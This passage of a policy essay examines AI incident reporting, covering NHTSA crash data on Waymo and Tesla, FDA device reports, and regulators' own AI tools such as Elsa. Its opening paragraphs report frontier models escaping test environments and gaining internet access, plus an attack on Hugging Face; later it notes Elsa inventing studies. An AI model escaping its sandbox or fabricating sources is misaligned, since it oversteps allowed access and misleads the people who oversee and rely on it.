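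The 2026 incidents show the risk of keeping incident reports secret. Anthropic searched its old tests because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its incident. If OpenAI had reported only to an emergency office, and the office had kept the report to itself, Anthropic might have gone on running tests that it wrongly believed had no internet access. An annual summary would have come too late. The office could keep the company's name and the technical details private and still warn every other developer within days.

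The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandated transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Confidential reports provide that transparency to the government, but very little of it to customers and potential victims. At a minimum, developers should have to notify any organisation their models break into. Anthropic did so three days after identifying the incidents, but SB 53 did not require it.

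Voluntary disclosure also penalises companies that are open about their failures. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly admitted that their models had escaped test environments. KQED noted that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others didn't mean they had had no incidents, and Meta later disclosed some of its own. Requiring every developer to report incidents would reduce the penalty for openness.

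Some safety systems also protect people from punishment when they report incidents. In American aviation, pilots who report their own mistakes get confidentiality and some relief from penalties. The same protection is harder to justify for an AI company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, people would probably call it cyber-espionage. If reporting gave a company immunity, the people it harmed could lose their right to compensation.

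It would be better to protect reports and the people who make them, while still holding the company responsible for the incident. A law could stop authorities from using a prompt report as evidence against the developer, but let them investigate the incident independently. It could also protect employees who report what their company hasn't. SB 53 has whistleblower protections, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies for them, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Outside researchers also need protection, particularly because most reporting channels don't let them stay anonymous.

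Reporting requirements don't help if a developer doesn't report an incident and nobody notices. An auditor could look for missing reports by comparing the company's internal incident log with the reports the state received. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be a good place to do this, if auditors can see the full log rather than a selection made by the company.

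## What crash and device reports reveal

California's first official summary of frontier AI incidents isn't due until 2027, but two American agencies have been collecting reports about AI products for years. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The FDA collects reports on medical devices, including those that use AI, in a database that dates from the 1990s. Both collections are useful for spotting possible faults but poor for estimating how common those faults are, mainly because neither records how much people use each product.

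### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order sets crash reporting rules only for the carmakers, suppliers and operators it names, currently 106. It covers Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to pay attention the whole time, and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they need no human driver within their service areas.

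NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version of the order, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the vehicle's automated driving or driver-assistance system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the order's other conditions are met.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
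| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Within 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't verified the facts. The definition of a crash is broad enough that an operator may have to report one in which nothing touched its robotaxi, such as when the robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

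The amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 made the order less demanding. It replaced a one-day deadline for some crashes with the five-day one, added the $1,000 threshold, and ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash. Companies also no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle was towed away. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some useful reports and did little about companies that under-report. The changes make trends harder to interpret, since a drop in reports after June 2025 could come from the new rules rather than fewer crashes.

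NHTSA has since decided to leave the order as it is for now. Its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), rejects most of the changes commenters proposed and mentions a plan to make the order a permanent regulation. The current version expires in April 2028.

The notice also gives the best estimate of current totals. NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports of Level 2 crashes a year, about as many as it has been receiving, and about 5,400 of crashes with automated driving systems. The second figure is far higher than in the order's early years. Researchers found only 977 separate incidents involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Much of the growth is due to increased driving. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, compared with about 50 million a year earlier.

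### Why the counts mislead

A company that reports 10 crashes in 5 million miles has a rate of 2 per million miles. With only 10 crashes, luck has a large effect on the rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 3.7 per million. Another company might report 40 crashes in 40 million miles, or 1 per million. It has four times as many crashes but half the rate, and that difference in rates could be partly luck, because the first company's interval just includes 1.

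Readers of NHTSA's data can't usually do this calculation, because the order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or how many vehicles they have on the road. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors release little or nothing.

Companies also find out about crashes in different ways. A robotaxi operator has sensors on its own vehicles and usually learns of a crash within minutes. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some can't send crash data to the manufacturer, which may hear about a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer with better data connections may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Ranking manufacturers by reported Level 2 crashes would therefore penalise those that monitor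 their cars best.

A count also doesn't show who was at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026 about a Waymo that had stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. An SUV came up behind at high speed, crossed two lanes and hit it, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. In the data, this is a serious-injury crash with automated driving engaged. (Waymo's description places Scottsdale in California. NHTSA publishes such descriptions as it receives them.)

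The word "engaged" also needs care, because the system may have been off when the car crashed. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so a driver could switch the system off, drive several hundred yards and crash, and the manufacturer would still have to report it. The written description of the crash might explain what happened, but companies can ask to keep it confidential, along with the version of the system and whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for. An outsider would most want these three details after a death. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes in the United States with one of Tesla's systems listed as engaged, and asked how much the public could learn from the redacted records.

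### Waymo compared with human drivers

The most careful recent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that American car insurers fund. It began with 1,692 records of Level 4 vehicles from the order's first three and a half years. Removing duplicates and updates left the 977 incidents. About a quarter of those had happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car, and excluding them left 736.

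Most of the 736 crashes were still too minor to compare with human crashes. People don't usually call the police about a scratched bumper, and around half of all human crashes never reach police records. The three researchers therefore read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had been an ordinary one, without expensive sensors or a well-known name on its side. At least two had to agree, and they discussed disagreements. They judged that 22% of the crashes would or might have been reported.

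The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, whose driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared this with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas and years, excluding freeways, which the driverless cars didn't use at the time. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. If the human rate is treated as exact, the uncertainty from having only 64 Waymo crashes puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%.

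The result depends much more on how the researchers interpreted the crash descriptions than on chance. They judged fewer than a fifth of the incidents with driverless Waymos serious enough to count, which implies that there were roughly 350 in all. Counting every incident would give about 7 per million miles and make Waymo look worse than human drivers, but the comparison would be unfair because most of the small bumps human drivers have go uncounted. Waymo's advantage would disappear if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 crashes, or nearly half of those they left out. Errors on that scale seem unlikely, though a smaller number would narrow the gap.

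Results also varied between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that some of this variation may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

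The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the study can't show how driverless cars would do on freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. It also pointed out that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that 31 of the 64 cars were empty and that 25 of those crashes only damaged property. The study's figure of 81% fewer injury crashes therefore probably overstates how much better the cars drive, although having nobody in the car to be hurt is also a real safety benefit.

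The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right standard for deciding whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer on average, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular robotaxi has a fault its maker ought to fix. A car can be safer than the average driver and still do something no sober driver would, such as entering a closed road.

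The study also cannot show whether driverless cars kill fewer people. Its data for those years include no fatal crash with a Level 4 vehicle. By the 3/*n* rule for rare failures, zero deaths in 50 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per 100 million miles. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so Waymo would need to drive several times as far without a death to show that it does better.

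Even so, this is good evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers did on the same kinds of road. The institute has no stake in Waymo, although it had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. The finding doesn't extend to Tesla, Zoox or any other company, and it covers less than a third of the driverless miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025.

### Mileage and the search for defects

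Reading every description by hand was slow for 977 incidents and won't be practical for 5,400 a year. In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, keep a single record for each crash, and stop companies from redacting whole descriptions. It also wanted the data to show the level of automation in use just before impact and the kind of damage, since "minor damage" could mean anything from a scratched bumper to a broken rear windshield.

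NHTSA answered in May that the order is an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and isn't currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. It declined to collect near misses because that would make extra work for companies. It also saw no need for independent verification of reports, which would slow reporting down. It does check police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies have failed to report.

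The agency's approach is reasonable for finding defects, because several reports of cars changing lanes into other vehicles are grounds to look further, however many miles the cars have driven. In May NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company that tests automated cars in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. The cars had moved into other vehicles' paths, failed to slow for stopped traffic and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and only one crash caused an injury, which was minor. By August the company had begun a recall to update the software.

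Avride said in its defence that its crashes had become steadily less frequent relative to its mileage. This may well be true, but the public data do not include the mileage needed to check it. The institute's request would add one number per city each month, which companies presumably already know. The benefit seems well worth the extra work, particularly as cities and states decide which robotaxi companies to allow on their streets.

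### Reports about AI medical devices

The FDA's system is older and broader. When manufacturers learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, they must report it, usually within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that would likely cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, so the FDA receives some of the near misses that NHTSA doesn't collect. Hospitals have to report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience.

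In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, and two products stood out: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The other devices had fewer than 20 reports between them, so at least 800 had none.

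Those 800 devices were not necessarily safe. Some may have worked well, and hospitals may hardly have used others, but in many cases probably nobody recognised a failure. When a glucose monitor gives an absurd reading, its owner can take another and complain. But if software and the radiologist both miss a small tumour on a scan, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later at a different hospital, where nobody knows that software was involved.

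The forms make this worse because they ask what happened in a particular event and sort it into categories such as death, injury and malfunction. That suits a pump that stops or a wire that breaks, but Babic and colleagues argue that the forms miss the characteristic ways AI goes wrong. A hospital's patients may differ from those in the training data, for instance because they are older. The relationship that the software learned may change, as when a new treatment alters how a disease looks on a scan. Software can also give very different answers for two nearly identical patients.

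A slow loss of accuracy doesn't produce a single event to report. If the software's detection rate falls from 95% to 88% over two years, each missed case looks like one of the occasional errors the manufacturer said to expect. Someone has to compare the software's answers with confirmed diagnoses over time to notice the fall. Many of the reports that Babic and colleagues examined also lacked basic information, which makes it harder to work out what went wrong.

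### Looking for a signal without counting users

Analysts of drug and device reports have long worked without knowing how many people used a product. One of their methods is to compare products by the share of reports about each problem, rather than by the number of reports. If a problem makes up an unusually large share of one device's reports, the device may be unusually prone to it.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of the FDA's 100 reports on one scan-reading program mention missed findings, as do 200 of its 4,000 reports on all other comparable devices. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 0.20/0.05, which is 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.1, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

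Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) described the method for drug reports. They treated a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there were at least three cases and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. The program in the example would easily meet these criteria. An analyst would then read the 20 reports, check for duplicates, and ask the manufacturer how many scans the program had processed and which versions were running.

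The ratio doesn't prove a defect, partly because it also depends on how many reports the program gets about other problems. Suppose 60 of the program's 100 reports concerned a login fault that hospitals would never have reported for a competing product. Without those reports, missed findings would be 20 of 40 and the ratio would be 10, although the program would have missed the same tumours. If hospitals had instead filed 300 more reports about the login fault, missed findings would be 20 of 400, the ratio would be 1, and the signal would disappear.

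Publicity can also create a signal. After a newspaper describes one missed cancer, doctors at other hospitals may review their records and report cases they would otherwise not have reported. The choice of comparison group also matters, since a program that reads scans will attract more complaints about missed findings than a glucose monitor does. A high ratio is a reason to find out how many scans the program read and how many findings it missed, since both numbers are needed to judge whether it is defective.

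The method can't be used for most AI devices because it needs a reasonable number of reports on the device in question, and hardly any of the 823 devices that Babic and colleagues studied had that many. The comparison group would also consist almost entirely of a few products, two of which do a quite different job from reading scans. More complete reporting would help here more than better statistics would.

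### Failures that nobody reports

Under-reporting is an old problem in medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the harmful drug reactions reported with those that occurred, and found a median estimate of 94% unreported. The figure doesn't transfer directly to AI, but doctors have decades of practice in recognising drug reactions and far less in recognising software errors.

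The share of failures that people report varies with how visible the failure is, who suffers it and how much trouble it is to complain, so comparing products by their report counts can mislead. If two devices each failed 100 times in a year, and hospitals reported half of one device's failures but a twentieth of the other's, the first would appear ten times as dangerous. Analysts could still compare products if people reported the same share of failures for each, even if that share were only one in ten.

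Reporting is uneven in public databases of AI incidents too, since most entries come from the news. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. One incident had 58 reports while others had one, and most of the most frequent submitters were current or former editors of the database. Richards and colleagues warn that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics drawn from the database.

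The database's founders modeled it on aviation and hoped that developers would learn from one another's mistakes. News stories rarely contain enough technical detail for that. Since 2023 the editors have also recorded companies' public responses, which could have supplied the missing detail, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one.

Richards and colleagues found the database more useful for studying how companies and lawmakers react. Contrary to their expectations, incidents with a clearly identifiable company behind them were not more likely to lead to a public response. Many incidents involving systems that a large technology company had both built and run led to few or no formal responses. Deepfakes by unknown people produced the strongest demands for new laws. The researchers also found tentative evidence that companies respond more fully when the victim is an organisation rather than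 an individual user, perhaps with a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

Developers can learn more from one well-investigated failure than from hundreds of news stories. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, official investigators published their findings on the software, the safety driver and the company. The researcher Macrae later used those reports and others to identify 24 sources of risk, many of them in how the company organised its work. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation. For example, a developer can read that a helpline chatbot told people with eating disorders to diet without learning what in its design or testing allowed it to.

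## How regulators use AI to find defects

Incident reports are becoming too numerous for staff to read one by one, so public bodies have started using AI for some of the work. Their software finds duplicate reports, fills in missing details, summarises what doctors and patients wrote, searches online shops for dangerous products, and grades the answers of models under test.

The US health department, which includes the FDA, listed around 450 uses of AI for the 2025 fiscal year, according to The Pharma Letter's *US health agency ramps up AI use as transparency gaps persist* (2026). The FDA's own list grew by 148% between 2024 and 2025, Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* The tools with the best published measurements are used on drug reports, but the same methods would suit reports about AI products.

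### Duplicate reports and missing ages

The FDA can receive several reports of a single drug reaction, for example from the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer. These duplicates can make a rare problem look common, or hide a real one by inflating the number of cases that analysts compare it with. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, examined 2,297 reports from 12 FDA safety reviews and judged 901 to be duplicates, in 237 sets. Only 16% of the sets agreed on all seven details checked, such as age, sex and suspected drug, so looking for exact matches on the form would have missed most of the duplicates.

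The researchers also used a language model to turn each written account into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, so they could score how alike two reports were. A cutoff of 0.72 caught 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of other pairs, but those other pairs were random and often concerned quite different drugs. Among reports from the same safety review, a cutoff of 0.76 caught 92% of duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 30% of other pairs.

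The software would wrongly flag too many pairs of reports as duplicates for a reviewer to check. A review with 200 reports has 19,900 possible pairs. If 50 of those pairs were duplicates, the software would flag about 46 of them, along with nearly 6,000 pairs that were not duplicates.

The duplicate finder that the FDA developed with contractors extracts medical details from a report's written account, combines them with the data in the form's boxes and estimates the probability that two reports match, according to HHS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*. HHS's 2024 inventory still listed the tool as in "implementation and assessment".

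Ball, Talal and colleagues (2024) report in *Trust but Verify: Lessons Learned for the Application of AI* that FDA safety reviewers tried a duplicate finder for six months and mostly liked it. The tool worked in much the same way as the reviewers did, and they could quickly check its suggestions. Some said it found duplicates they would have missed.

The reviewers were much less willing to use software that estimated whether a drug had caused the reaction. In one FDA study, three experts separated reports in which the drug was at least a possible cause from those in which it was an unlikely cause or there was no way to tell. All three agreed on only 61% of the reports. If experts disagree that often, developers have no reliable answers for training the software or measuring its accuracy. Ball, an FDA official, has said AI can't yet fully replace people in this work, according to Citeline's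 *AI and Adverse Events*.

Much simpler software can be useful too. Many drug reports leave the age box empty, so FDA staff wrote a program that searches the written account for a number followed by "years" or "years old". Ma (2025) reports in *Natural Language Processing in FDA Post-Marketing Activities* that the program was 98.5% accurate on a test sample. It found ages for another million reports and cut the share with no age from 37% to 27%. The number of reports known to concern children under six more than doubled, which makes problems that affect only young children easier to notice. A similar program could extract software versions from reports about AI products, but only if the reports include them.

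### Matching news stories to known incidents

Editors of the AI Incident Database decide by hand whether a new report describes an incident already in the database. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could suggest the match. They had 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, and used three-quarters of the data to train the models, an eighth to adjust them and an eighth, or 475 reports, for the final test. As in the FDA study, the software compared texts by meaning, ranking all the known incidents by their similarity to each report.

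| Method | Correct incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| Matching words, without a neural network | 58.4% |
| Best language model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best language model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% |

Judging by its ranking scores, the best model put the correct incident first about 95% of the time. It is small enough for a volunteer project to run on an ordinary workstation. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on progressively larger batches of reports in date order. Its top-three score rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, though it dipped to 88.3% in between.

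These scores are very good, but the task was somewhat easier than the editors' real one. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the software never had to recognise a new one. The software always produces a list, so an editor still has to notice when nothing on it fits. Russo and colleagues hadn't tried it in the editors' daily work. They also point out that similar wording may not mean a similar cause. Of two stories about a car hitting a cyclist, one might involve a faulty sensor and the other a bad update.

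### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 reports, of which 1% are serious. It uses a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the serious reports and 95% of the others. The classifier flags 950 of the 1,000 serious reports and misses 50. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 others, or 4,950. Only about 16% of the 5,900 flagged reports are serious.

The percentage depends heavily on how common serious reports are, even if the classifier stays the same.

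| Serious reports in 100,000 | Serious reports flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |

A single accuracy figure can therefore be misleading. With 1,000 serious reports, software that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

A classifier can help staff decide which reports to read first even if most of its flags are wrong. At ten minutes a report, staff would need about 980 hours to read the 5,900 flagged reports, compared with almost 16,700 hours to read all 100,000. By reading only the flagged reports, they would find 95% of all the serious reports in about 6% of the time. But the agency shouldn't order a recall or publish a company's name based on a flag alone, because five out of six flags are wrong.

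The 50 missed reports may not matter much if they concern well-known faults, because the software will catch other reports of the same faults. However, software often makes the same mistake on similar text. If it doesn't recognise a new kind of failure, such as a chatbot that gradually encourages a delusion, it could miss every report of that failure.

Agencies can look for missed reports by having people read a random sample of those the software didn't flag, but the sample has to be large. With 50 serious reports among 94,100 unflagged ones, a sample of 1,000 has about a 59% chance of containing none. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none would rule out only a miss rate above 0.3%, or about 280 serious reports. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50, staff would need to read about 5,500. They could find more for the same effort by concentrating on reports that scored just below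 the cutoff, while still reading some at random in case the software gave serious reports very low scores.

Raising the cutoff for flagging a case makes a larger share of the flags correct, but more true cases are missed. Ma describes software that looks for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, in medical records. Earlier methods were right in 63% of the cases they flagged, and the FDA programme that wanted to use the results required at least 80%. The new software reached 79%, but at that setting it found only 66% of the true cases. Missing that many could be acceptable in a study comparing two drugs, but the software would be a poor way to look for the first signs of a dangerous product.

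Companies that monitor their own AI systems face the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitoring produces many alerts, which people then have to sort and check.

### Elsa's summaries and invented studies

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for its own staff, for jobs such as summarising adverse events, reviewing clinical trial plans and choosing which sites to inspect. At first, staff had to upload the documents they wanted it to use.

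Version 4.0, released in May 2026, draws on HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the FDA's sources of applications and submissions. According to the FDA's announcement, staff can ask questions across this data, draft documents, make charts and search scanned papers. The agency has also begun combining its systems for reports on drugs, devices and other products. It moved its drug reports into the combined system on 11 March 2026 and plans to use AI in that system to digitise reports and remove private details.

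The FDA says that human experts verify Elsa's inputs, analysis and use of the results, but its announcement gives no accuracy figure. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some staff found the first version accurate and helpful, while others said it gave wrong answers. Athni (2026) says in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that Elsa made up studies and misrepresented real ones.

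A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but catching an omission is harder because it requires reading the original reports. If Elsa summarises 200 reports and leaves out the three that describe a new fault, the summary may still look good. A safer design would link every claim to its source report and list the reports the summary didn't use, so that staff could check the claims and read some of the unused reports.

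Athni also worries that, in the longer term, one mistake could spread through several stages of a review because Elsa is now connected to so much of the agency's data, and that reviewers who rely on summaries may gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes. Checking for mistakes also takes staff time, and the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them.

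Elsa's main supporters, commissioner Marty Makary, who launched it, and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh, had also left by July 2026. Bilodeau reports that the acting commissioner still calls AI a top priority. In November the FDA confirmed on its website that employees use such AI tools.

### Searching shops for dangerous goods

The European Commission's web crawler looks for products that authorities have already found dangerous. National authorities post alerts about these products on Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous goods other than food and medical products. The crawler searches web shops and online marketplaces for them and lists the ones still on sale, according to the European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025). National officials use the list to request removals. The crawler has run since 2022 and searches in all the official languages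 of the European Economic Area, Eunews reports.

The European Commission's web crawler checked more than 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found over 20,800 dangerous products still on sale, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026). The summary doesn't give the number of false matches or successful removals. Officials could estimate the false matches by checking a few hundred matches at random. They could also search by hand for a sample of recalled products and compare the results with the crawler's to estimate how many it misses.

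Even a perfect crawler of this kind wouldn't find new defects. It could help with AI toys, because a seller can easily relist a toy under another name, but an authority would first have to test the toy and post an alert.

### Models that mark other models' tests

UK AISI uses AI to test AI with Inspect, evaluation software it released publicly in 2024. Inspect gives a model questions from a dataset, along with any tools the model needs, and sends the answers to a scorer. For written answers, the scorer can be another language model, which reads the question, the marking scheme and the answer, then gives a mark.

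A regulator can use one AI model to grade thousands of another model's answers overnight, but the grader may share the tested model's mistakes. If both models learned the same false claim about a laboratory method, the grader will mark a wrong answer as correct. Running the same grader again won't help much, because it will probably make the same mistake.

Suppose 100 answers are wrong and the first grader passes 10 of them. A second grader with the same error rate, but independent errors, would catch about nine of the 10. If both graders had learned from many of the same web pages, the second might catch only three or four. Inspect lets testers use several graders and take a majority vote. Choosing graders from different suppliers makes shared errors less likely, but they can still occur because AI companies train their models on much of the same text.

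A better check is to have experts mark a random sample, particularly if they don't see the automated marks first. When UK AISI compares its graders with experts, it should include enough answers from each new model, because a grader that was reliable on last year's short, clumsy answers may give fluent ones marks that are too high.

If an institute grades answers with a commercial model that runs on a developer's servers, the developer may see the questions and the marking scheme. The institute can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model may be a weaker grader.

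### Relying on the companies under supervision

The FDA's Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Clinical Leader (2026). Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that the health department told its employees to stop using Claude but let them continue using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. One FDA employee told NOTUS that a Claude model was by far the most useful AI tool available to staff. The FDA moved Elsa to Gemini.

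In this case the government cut off the supply, but a supplier could also force a change of model by raising its prices or withdrawing the old one. The old accuracy checks would then no longer apply, because the new model will make different mistakes. The FDA would normally expect a device maker to retest its product after such a change. Elsa doesn't diagnose patients, so it may not need equally strict tests, but the agency could keep a few hundred old reports with known answers and run every new model on them before staff rely on it.

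Changing suppliers also puts confidential data at risk. Elsa handles companies' unpublished applications, and Chew and Yang warn in *Navigating Elsa's AI Transition* (2026) that a rushed move could send this information through less thoroughly tested systems. Elsa's hosting seems to have changed too. Axios reported in *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025) that the FDA had built Elsa in Amazon's government cloud, but the agency now says it runs in Google's. The FDA says Elsa doesn't train on staff's inputs or companies' submissions, which is an important protection but doesn't cover how long a supplier stores the data or who can read it.

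The conflict of interest is more direct for an institute that tests frontier models. If it uses Google's model to grade answers from both Google's and OpenAI's models, the grader may give Google's answers higher marks because their style resembles its own, even if Google does nothing improper. The institute could check by having OpenAI's model mark the same answers. If the ranking changed, people would have to mark the disputed answers before anyone published a comparison.

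## Correction, withdrawal and compensation

Once reports point to a possible defect, an authority has to confirm it, get the company to correct it and check that the correction worked. The best-documented example for an AI product is Tesla's Autopilot. The recall came a little over two years after American officials opened their first investigation. Three years later, they don't appear to have decided whether the recall worked.

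### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it the whole time. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. In June 2022, NHTSA widened the investigation to examine whether the system made drivers supervise the car less carefully.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyzes 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot wasn't in use or the crash was unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. At least 13 of the crashes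 were fatal.

The alleged defect was in the design, since the software largely did what Tesla intended. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, which gave drivers confidence in it, but it did too little to make sure they were paying attention. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) notes that Tesla recalled the cars but made clear that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. A carmaker can argue that drivers who ignore its instructions cause their own crashes, but NHTSA answered that the misuse was foreseeable. That seems right, because the designer knows that some of two million drivers will always be distracted.

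Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023 without an order from NHTSA, whose officials had started discussing their concerns with the company on 16 October. To force a recall, the agency would have had to issue an initial decision, hear Tesla's response and then issue a final order, which Tesla could have fought in court. A voluntary recall is much quicker, but it lets the company propose its own repair.

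Tesla's repair was a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts. On two models the warnings became larger and moved higher up the screen. The car monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. The update also added a setting for drivers who nudge the wheel and cancel the automatic steering without noticing, while the cruise control keeps the car moving. With the setting on, the nudge also cancels the cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

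### Did the repair work?

Tesla had updated about 90% of the recalled cars by its first quarterly report in May 2024 and 98.8% by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit reach that rate. But these figures count a car as remedied once it has received the update, even if the driver never turns on the new steering setting, which is off by default in cars that Tesla updated after sale.

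NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed the original investigation. It had already found 20 crashes in updated cars, including all three types of crash it had identified before. Its test centre blocked the cabin camera and could not find a difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. Drivers could switch the new steering setting on and off, even while driving.

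The 20 crashes don't by themselves show that the repair failed, because nobody expected it to prevent every crash. If 25 such crashes were expected in the updated cars at the old rate, 20 or fewer would occur by chance about 19% of the time. If 40 were expected, a fall to 20 would be strong evidence of improvement. NHTSA therefore demanded weekly mileage from Tesla, with Autopilot on and off and with and without the update. The public crash data don't include these figures, so only the agency and Tesla can do the calculation.

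NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also reports that Tesla had released other updates, outside the recall, for problems that NHTSA had already pointed out, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. These updates may well have made the cars safer, but an ordinary update, unlike a recall, doesn't oblige the company to describe the defect publicly, notify owners or report how many cars it has repaired.

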